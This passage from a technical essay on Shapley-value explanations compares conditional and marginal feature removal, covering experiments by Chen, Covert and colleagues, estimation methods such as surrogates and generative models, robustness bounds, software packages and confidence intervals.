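which is exactly its marginal credit. The total reduction after $k$ changes is the sum of $k$ marginal credits, so changing the features with the largest ones first must do at least as well as any other order. Chen and colleagues explain the result in much the same way. The test does confirm that conditional credit can point to features that have no effect on the decision. It is less informative about what an applicant should do, since the features include age, and changing one circumstance may change others.

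The third test used real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response by summing the activity of 40 randomly chosen genes and adding noise. They fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and ranked the genes by their average credit. Conditional removal found more of the 40 genes than marginal removal at every position in the ranking, and both did better than chance.

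The Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. If it drops the gene that matters, marginal removal gives that gene no credit, while conditional removal gives it part of the credit for the gene that the Lasso kept. A biologist choosing genes for further experiments would prefer the conditional result, and this is the paper's best evidence that Dummy isn't always desirable.

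Using a different model can also solve the problem. Elastic Net is a linear regression that tends to spread its coefficients over correlated features. Marginal removal found more of the true genes with Elastic Net than with the Lasso, and Chen and colleagues judged this about as effective as conditional removal with the Lasso. Tuning and fitting Elastic Net took seconds on a 2018 MacBook Pro, while the calculations for conditional removal took six hours. Chen and colleagues therefore preferred Elastic Net even for learning about the data. The test suited linear models because the response was a simple sum of gene activity, and they left open whether the approach would work for other kinds of models.

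### Covert's concessions

In *Explaining by Removing* (2021), Covert and colleagues accept that conditional removal can make a feature look important when the model doesn't use it. They consider this useful for detecting bias and discovering relationships in the world, but say it may confuse users in other cases. They say other approaches may be preferable for users who care more about how the model calculates its predictions, and cite the causal methods of Janzing and colleagues and of Heskes and colleagues.

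On bias, Covert addresses a different question from Sundararajan and Najmi, so their positions only appear to conflict. A lender's model may leave out ethnicity but use postcodes correlated with it. Marginal removal correctly shows that ethnicity is not an input, and conditional removal correctly shows that the predictions carry information about it. An auditor would benefit from computing both, because conditional credit alone can't distinguish a model that uses ethnicity from one that uses only postcodes.

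Covert and colleagues also accept that perfectly correlated features always get equal credit under conditional removal, even if the model uses only one of them. They mention two ways to avoid this. One is to remove features differently, as Janzing and colleagues do. The other is to keep conditional removal but change the Shapley value, averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. With this change, if one of two identical features causes the other, the cause gets all the credit.

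Changing the Shapley value has its own drawback, as Heskes and colleagues show with a model that returns 1 when exactly one of two independent binary inputs is 1. If each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, both get a credit of one quarter when the output is 1. If the analyst declares that the first input precedes the second, the first gets zero and the second gets one half, even though neither input affects the other.

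Lundberg and Lee co-wrote both the 2020 and 2021 papers, which agree on most of the facts but recommend different defaults. In the 2020 paper, Chen and colleagues call being true to the model "the best choice for most applications of explainable AI", since the goal is usually to explain the model itself. In the 2021 paper, *Explaining by Removing*, Covert and colleagues default to conditional removal and treat an interest in the model's mechanism as a reason to depart from it. The 2020 paper doesn't back up "most" with a count of applications, and the 2021 paper doesn't estimate how many users marginal removal would serve better. Someone could therefore accept all of Covert's theory and still think that marginal removal is better for most users.

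Covert's position is best dated to 2021. The slides for Covert's teaching a year later, *Removal-based explanations* (Covert and Lee, 2022), list default values, random values, separate models, models that accept missing features, and blurring as ways to remove features, without recommending any of them.

### How analysts judge the explanations

Most of this debate relies on assumptions about what users want or find confusing. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to eight ways of removing features. Their 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases involving fraud, credit, income and maternal health. Participants saw a model's risk score and, except in some cases used for comparison, a chart of the four features with the largest credits. They judged whether each case was risky, and rated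 their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

No method reliably improved the accuracy of their decisions. The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The ratios for accuracy and confidence compare each method with giving no explanation, and the ratios for clarity compare it with the average explanation.

| How missing features are replaced | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
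|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional removal | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Marginal removal | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Each feature drawn independently | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |

Participants found the explanations clearest when each missing feature was drawn independently, as in QII. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues call this variant "joint-marginal", which is easy to confuse with marginal removal as defined here. They suggest that people may find explanations that are true to the model easier to follow. The ratings support this only to a limited extent, because marginal removal scored no better than conditional removal for clarity.

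Conditional removal clearly raised confidence without improving accuracy, which worries Oliveira e Silva and colleagues because overconfident analysts may rely too much on the model. However, participants saw rougher estimates of the conditional credits than of the marginal ones. The study used neural networks to estimate credits quickly, and these estimates agreed with a slower reference calculation on the most important feature 63 percent of the time for conditional removal and 80 percent for marginal removal. Participants were also judging individual cases, while Covert and colleagues most clearly recommend conditional removal for checking a model for bias and looking for relationships in data.

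## What conditional removal costs, and what the tests show

Marginal removal is easy because the rows of the dataset are already samples from the distribution it requires. Conditional removal requires a different distribution for each subset of features and each combination of values those features can take. Twelve features have 4,096 subsets, and the 784 pixels of a small image have more than $10^{236}$.

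The simplest estimate for conditional removal averages the model's output over rows that match on the remaining features, but such rows are often scarce. In their 2022 survey, Chen and colleagues give the example of someone 5.879 feet tall. If nobody else in the data has exactly that height, the average is the model's prediction for that person, and removing the other features appears to have no effect. Accepting anyone within 0.025 feet gives more rows, but the analyst must decide what counts as similar, and matches soon run out as more features remain. If a tenth of the rows are close enough on each of ten independent features, only one row in ten billion is close enough on all ten.

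### What marginal sampling does to SAGE

Because of this difficulty, Covert and colleagues computed SAGE with marginal sampling in 2020, although they called its off-manifold inputs undesirable. Their algorithm picks a labelled example and a random order of the features, then adds the features one at a time. At each step it fills in the missing features from other rows, averages the model's outputs, and credits the new feature with the fall in the loss. The estimate is each feature's average credit over many examples and orders. They proved that the estimates converge to the true SAGE values if the filled-in values come from the conditional distribution.

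In the earlier example, where the label is $x_1$ plus noise and the features have a correlation of 0.8, the algorithm with marginal sampling converges to SAGE values of 1 and 0, instead of the 0.68 and 0.32 that conditional removal gives. Both pairs sum to 1 because the two methods agree when the model has all its features or none.

Marginal sampling also breaks SAGE's connection to mutual information, as Covert and colleagues acknowledge, and the sign of a SAGE value can then mislead. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal and the model returns $2x_1 - x_2$. On real data this is the best possible prediction of the label, and conditional removal gives each feature a value of one half. Under marginal removal, keeping only $x_2$ makes the restricted model return $-x_2$, which is less accurate than always predicting the average. The SAGE values are then 2 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$, and a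 user might wrongly conclude that $x_2$ makes the model less accurate.

### Estimating the conditional distribution

*Explaining by Removing* describes several better approximations. The quickest is to assume a parametric form, such as a multivariate normal distribution. The analyst estimates the means and covariances once, and these determine the conditional distribution for every subset of features. A Gaussian copula relaxes the assumption by letting each feature have any distribution, but it keeps the normal form for the dependence between features. If the assumed form is wrong, the estimates can be badly biased.

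A generative model makes weaker assumptions. It is a neural network that learns to fill in any set of missing features with plausible values. The analyst runs the model being explained on many of these completed inputs and averages the outputs. Since the generative model doesn't depend on the model being explained, Chen and colleagues suggest that researchers could share one for a popular dataset. However, it is hard to check whether the network has learned all the conditional distributions well.

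Other approaches estimate the restricted model's output directly. Training a separate model for each subset of features gives the same answer as conditional removal if every model is optimal, but the number of models quickly becomes impractical. A developer can also hide random features while training the original model, so that it learns to predict from any subset. This takes only one model, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model.

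A surrogate model avoids both problems. The analyst trains one extra model $F$ to reproduce the original model's predictions when some features are hidden, marking each hidden feature with a value that never occurs in the data. Training minimises

$$\text{average over } X \text{ and } S \text{ of } \ell\big(F(X_S), f(X)\big)$$

where $S$ is a random subset of features to keep. With squared error, this is the closest-model problem from the SAGE paper, posed for all subsets at once. For each subset, the best $F$ is the conditional average of $f$. Covert and colleagues prove that cross-entropy gives the same result for classifiers. Training needs no labels, because the target is $f(X)$.

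The choice of $S$ must not depend on the input. If training tended to hide a patient's blood pressure when it was high, the surrogate could learn to treat a hidden value as a sign of high blood pressure. Covert and colleagues note that L2X, an earlier method that trains a surrogate while learning which features to keep, breaks this rule, and that its successor REAL-X corrects the problem.

Chen and colleagues consider generative and surrogate models the most promising options. A surrogate needs one run per subset, while a generative model needs many samples. FastSHAP, one of the methods in their survey, uses a surrogate for the restricted model and weighted least squares for the Shapley values. KernelSHAP uses the same kind of regression with marginal sampling, so the two methods can disagree even if both work perfectly.

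Flexible models reduce the estimation error but don't eliminate it. Of the 24 algorithms in the survey, nine use conditional removal and eight use marginal removal. Chen and colleagues rate five of the marginal algorithms as free of bias, but none of the conditional ones.

The size of the bias is usually unknown, because outside simulations nobody knows the true conditional distribution. Analysts can still rank estimators, as Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, explain. For each estimate $\hat v(S, x)$ of the restricted model's output, they compute the mean squared difference from the full prediction:

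$$\text{MSE}_v = \text{average over } S \text{ and } x \text{ of } \big(f(x) - \hat v(S, x)\big)^2$$

This score equals the estimator's squared error plus a constant that is the same for every estimator, by the same two-term split that shows conditional removal to be closest to $f$. The score can therefore rank estimators, but because the constant is unknown, it can't show whether the best one is good. In the two-feature model with only $x_2$ kept, a perfect estimator scores 0.36 and marginal sampling scores 1, but an analyst who saw the 0.36 could not tell that it was the minimum. The score also can't settle the wider dispute between conditional and marginal removal, because it counts any departure from the conditional average as error.

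### The 2021 experiments

Covert and colleagues compared removal methods on three datasets, using a surrogate for conditional removal. On census data, their model used 12 features to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. With so few features, they could train a separate model for every subset and use the resulting explanations as a reference. Across 256 people, the surrogate's explanations were on average the closest to the reference, though it occasionally made large errors. Marginal removal was sometimes about as close.

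Sampling missing features by marginal removal gave almost identical explanations to drawing each one independently. Covert and colleagues inferred that either the features depended only weakly on one another or the model had not captured the dependence. The census data were therefore a mild test of marginal removal. The reference is also based on the assumption that conditional removal is the goal, so the result supports using the surrogate to estimate conditional removal but is not evidence that conditional removal is the right goal.

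The second experiment used MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Covert and colleagues explained a neural network's loss on 100 digits, ranked the pixels by their credit, and deleted them in order, starting with the most important. A good ranking should make the loss rise quickly, so a higher deletion score is better. Deleting pixels also requires a removal method, and they tried three. The table gives the scores for explanations based on Shapley values.

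| How the test deletes pixels | Explanation replaces pixels with zero | Explanation uses marginal removal | Explanation uses a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets them to zero | 10.286 | 6.797 | 4.443 |
| Hides them from the surrogate | 0.466 | 1.451 | 3.151 |
| Hides them from a new model trained with missing pixels | 0.690 | 1.781 | 3.728 |

When the test set pixels to zero, the explanation that also used zeros scored best by a wide margin, and the one that used the surrogate scored worst. When the test used the surrogate for masking, the order reversed. Someone who saw only one of these results could draw the wrong conclusion about which explanation was best.

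The method that wins under zeroing has the obvious flaw that it gives no credit to a pixel that is already zero, because replacing it with zero changes nothing. The gap at the top of a handwritten 4 consists of zero pixels, yet it distinguishes the 4 from a 9.

The test in the last row favours conditional methods, even though no explanation used the new model. A model trained with missing pixels learns to predict the digit from whatever pixels remain, which is also what conditional removal approximates when the original model is accurate. Covert and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and also that the test measures how informative the pixels are rather than how the original network uses them.

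They conclude that evaluation metrics tend to give better scores to explanations that remove features the same way the metric does, and advise users to choose a test that matches their purpose. The same bias affects the 2020 loan experiment, where replacing features with their means was bound to favour the marginal ranking. Deletion scores therefore cannot settle whether conditional or marginal removal is better.

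The third experiment had the clearer purpose of finding informative genes. The data covered 100 randomly selected genes in 510 breast cancer patients, and a logistic regression predicted each tumour's molecular subtype. Covert and colleagues ranked the genes by how much they reduced the model's overall loss, then trained new models on the top gene, the top two, and so on up to the top 20. Ranking genes by Shapley values computed with the surrogate, which is roughly conditional SAGE, gave the lowest average loss.

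This result is better evidence for conditional removal than the digit test, because the new models predicted real labels and a biologist might want such a list. Conditional removal could also have lost, since it can rank two nearly identical genes highly even though the second would add little to a new model. But the result comes from one small dataset, and while it shows that the ranking is useful for learning about tumours, it doesn't show that the ranking describes the logistic regression correctly. Several of the top genes, including ESR1, already had documented links to breast cancer, but Covert and colleagues did not score the methods on such links because the literature was too ambiguous.

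### Trade-offs and robustness

In the 2022 survey, joint first authors Covert and Chen and their colleagues recommend conditional removal for finding out what information a model depends on, and marginal removal for describing the model as a function, which helps with debugging. They consider ease of estimation an important advantage of marginal removal. They prefer both to causal methods for most practical purposes, because analysts seldom know what causes what.

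They also argue that having two answers isn't a defect peculiar to Shapley values. Linear regression has a similar difficulty. When two features are highly correlated, very different coefficients can give equally accurate predictions, and the data alone don't show which feature deserves the credit.

A later paper compares how stable the explanations are. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, ask how far the credits can move when the input or the model changes slightly. They assume that the model's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs and never exceeds $B$ in size. For Shapley values with $d$ features, they prove that

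$$\|\phi(f, x) - \phi(f, x')\| \le 2\sqrt{d}\; K\, \|x - x'\|$$

where $K$ is $L$ for marginal removal and $L + 2BM$ for conditional removal. $M$ limits how quickly the distribution of the removed features can change as the remaining features change. Under conditional removal, a small change to a remaining feature also changes the values that replace the missing ones, so the credits have more room to move.

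$M$ is zero when the features are independent and grows as they become more correlated. For two standard normal features, Lin and colleagues' formula for normal data gives an $M$ of about 1.05 at a correlation of 0.8 and about 5 at 0.99. For a classifier that outputs a probability, conditional removal therefore adds about 2.1 to $K$ at a correlation of 0.8 and about 10 at 0.99.

The comparison reverses when the model changes and the input stays the same. Lin and colleagues prove that

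$$\|\phi(f, x) - \phi(f', x)\| \le 2\sqrt{d}\; \max |f - f'|$$

The maximum covers every possible input for marginal removal, but only inputs that can occur in real data for conditional removal. Two models that agree on all real inputs must get the same explanation under conditional removal but can get different ones under marginal removal, as with the earlier models $x_1 + c(x_1 - x_2)$. A model's behaviour on off-manifold inputs can therefore make a marginal explanation misleading without affecting any real prediction.

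These are worst-case limits, and Lin and colleagues say they are often much larger than the changes seen in experiments. The theorems also assume that the restricted model is exact. A poor estimate of the conditional distribution can generate off-manifold inputs, which weakens the protection against changes in the model.

### Software and confidence intervals

The software has improved since Covert's experiments, but marginal removal remains the usual choice. Jullum and colleagues' package, shapr, works in R and Python and offers eight ways to estimate conditional values for ordinary tabular data, including ones based on normal distributions, copulas, generative models and surrogates. They report that almost all other packages for Shapley explanations compute only marginal values.

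The eight methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. One fits a decision tree to nearly every subset of features, so 20 features would need more than a million trees, while the package's generative model uses a single network for every subset. The package also samples and weights subsets better than standard KernelSHAP, so it needs 5 to 50 percent as many for the same accuracy. This reduces the computation but doesn't correct a poor estimate of the conditional distribution.

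The Python package that Covert and colleagues released for SAGE still has no dedicated tool for conditional sampling, though users can supply a surrogate. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) provides both marginal and conditional SAGE in R. Its users can sample from a normal distribution, which is fast but handles only numerical features, or use tree-based methods, which also handle categorical features. The Python package fippy also offers both versions of SAGE.

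Burk and colleagues leave out the confidence intervals that Covert's team proposed for SAGE because it is unclear how often those intervals contain the true value. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* proposes a replacement for conditional SAGE that measures how well the restricted model reproduces the full model's output. Under squared error, the replacement gives the same values as SAGE if the model is optimal.

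Averaging a limited number of samples leaves random error, which makes the squared difference between $f(x)$ and the restricted model's output too large on average. The method corrects this bias by splitting the samples into two independent halves, computing the difference from each half, and multiplying the two results. Because the random errors are independent, they cancel on average, and the product has the correct expected value.

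In simulations with 500 observations and independent features, the 95 percent intervals contained the true value between 91 and 96 percent of the time. They contained it less often when features were correlated, which is when the choice of removal method matters most. With a correlation of 0.9 between two features, the intervals contained the true values only 73 and 68 percent of the time, and larger samples did not solve the problem. For such strongly correlated features, the paper recommends reporting one importance value for the whole group or estimating the uncertainty by resampling the data.

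Another simulation used the model $2x_1 + x_3$, with a correlation of 0.8 between $x_1$ and the unused feature $x_2$. The true conditional values for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 2.72 and 1.28, and the marginal values are 4 and 0. The conditional intervals for $x_2$ excluded zero in all 60 simulated datasets, correctly indicating that $x_2$ carries information about the prediction, but they contained the true value of 1.28 in only 70 percent of the datasets. The marginal intervals for $x_2$ excluded zero in 5 percent.
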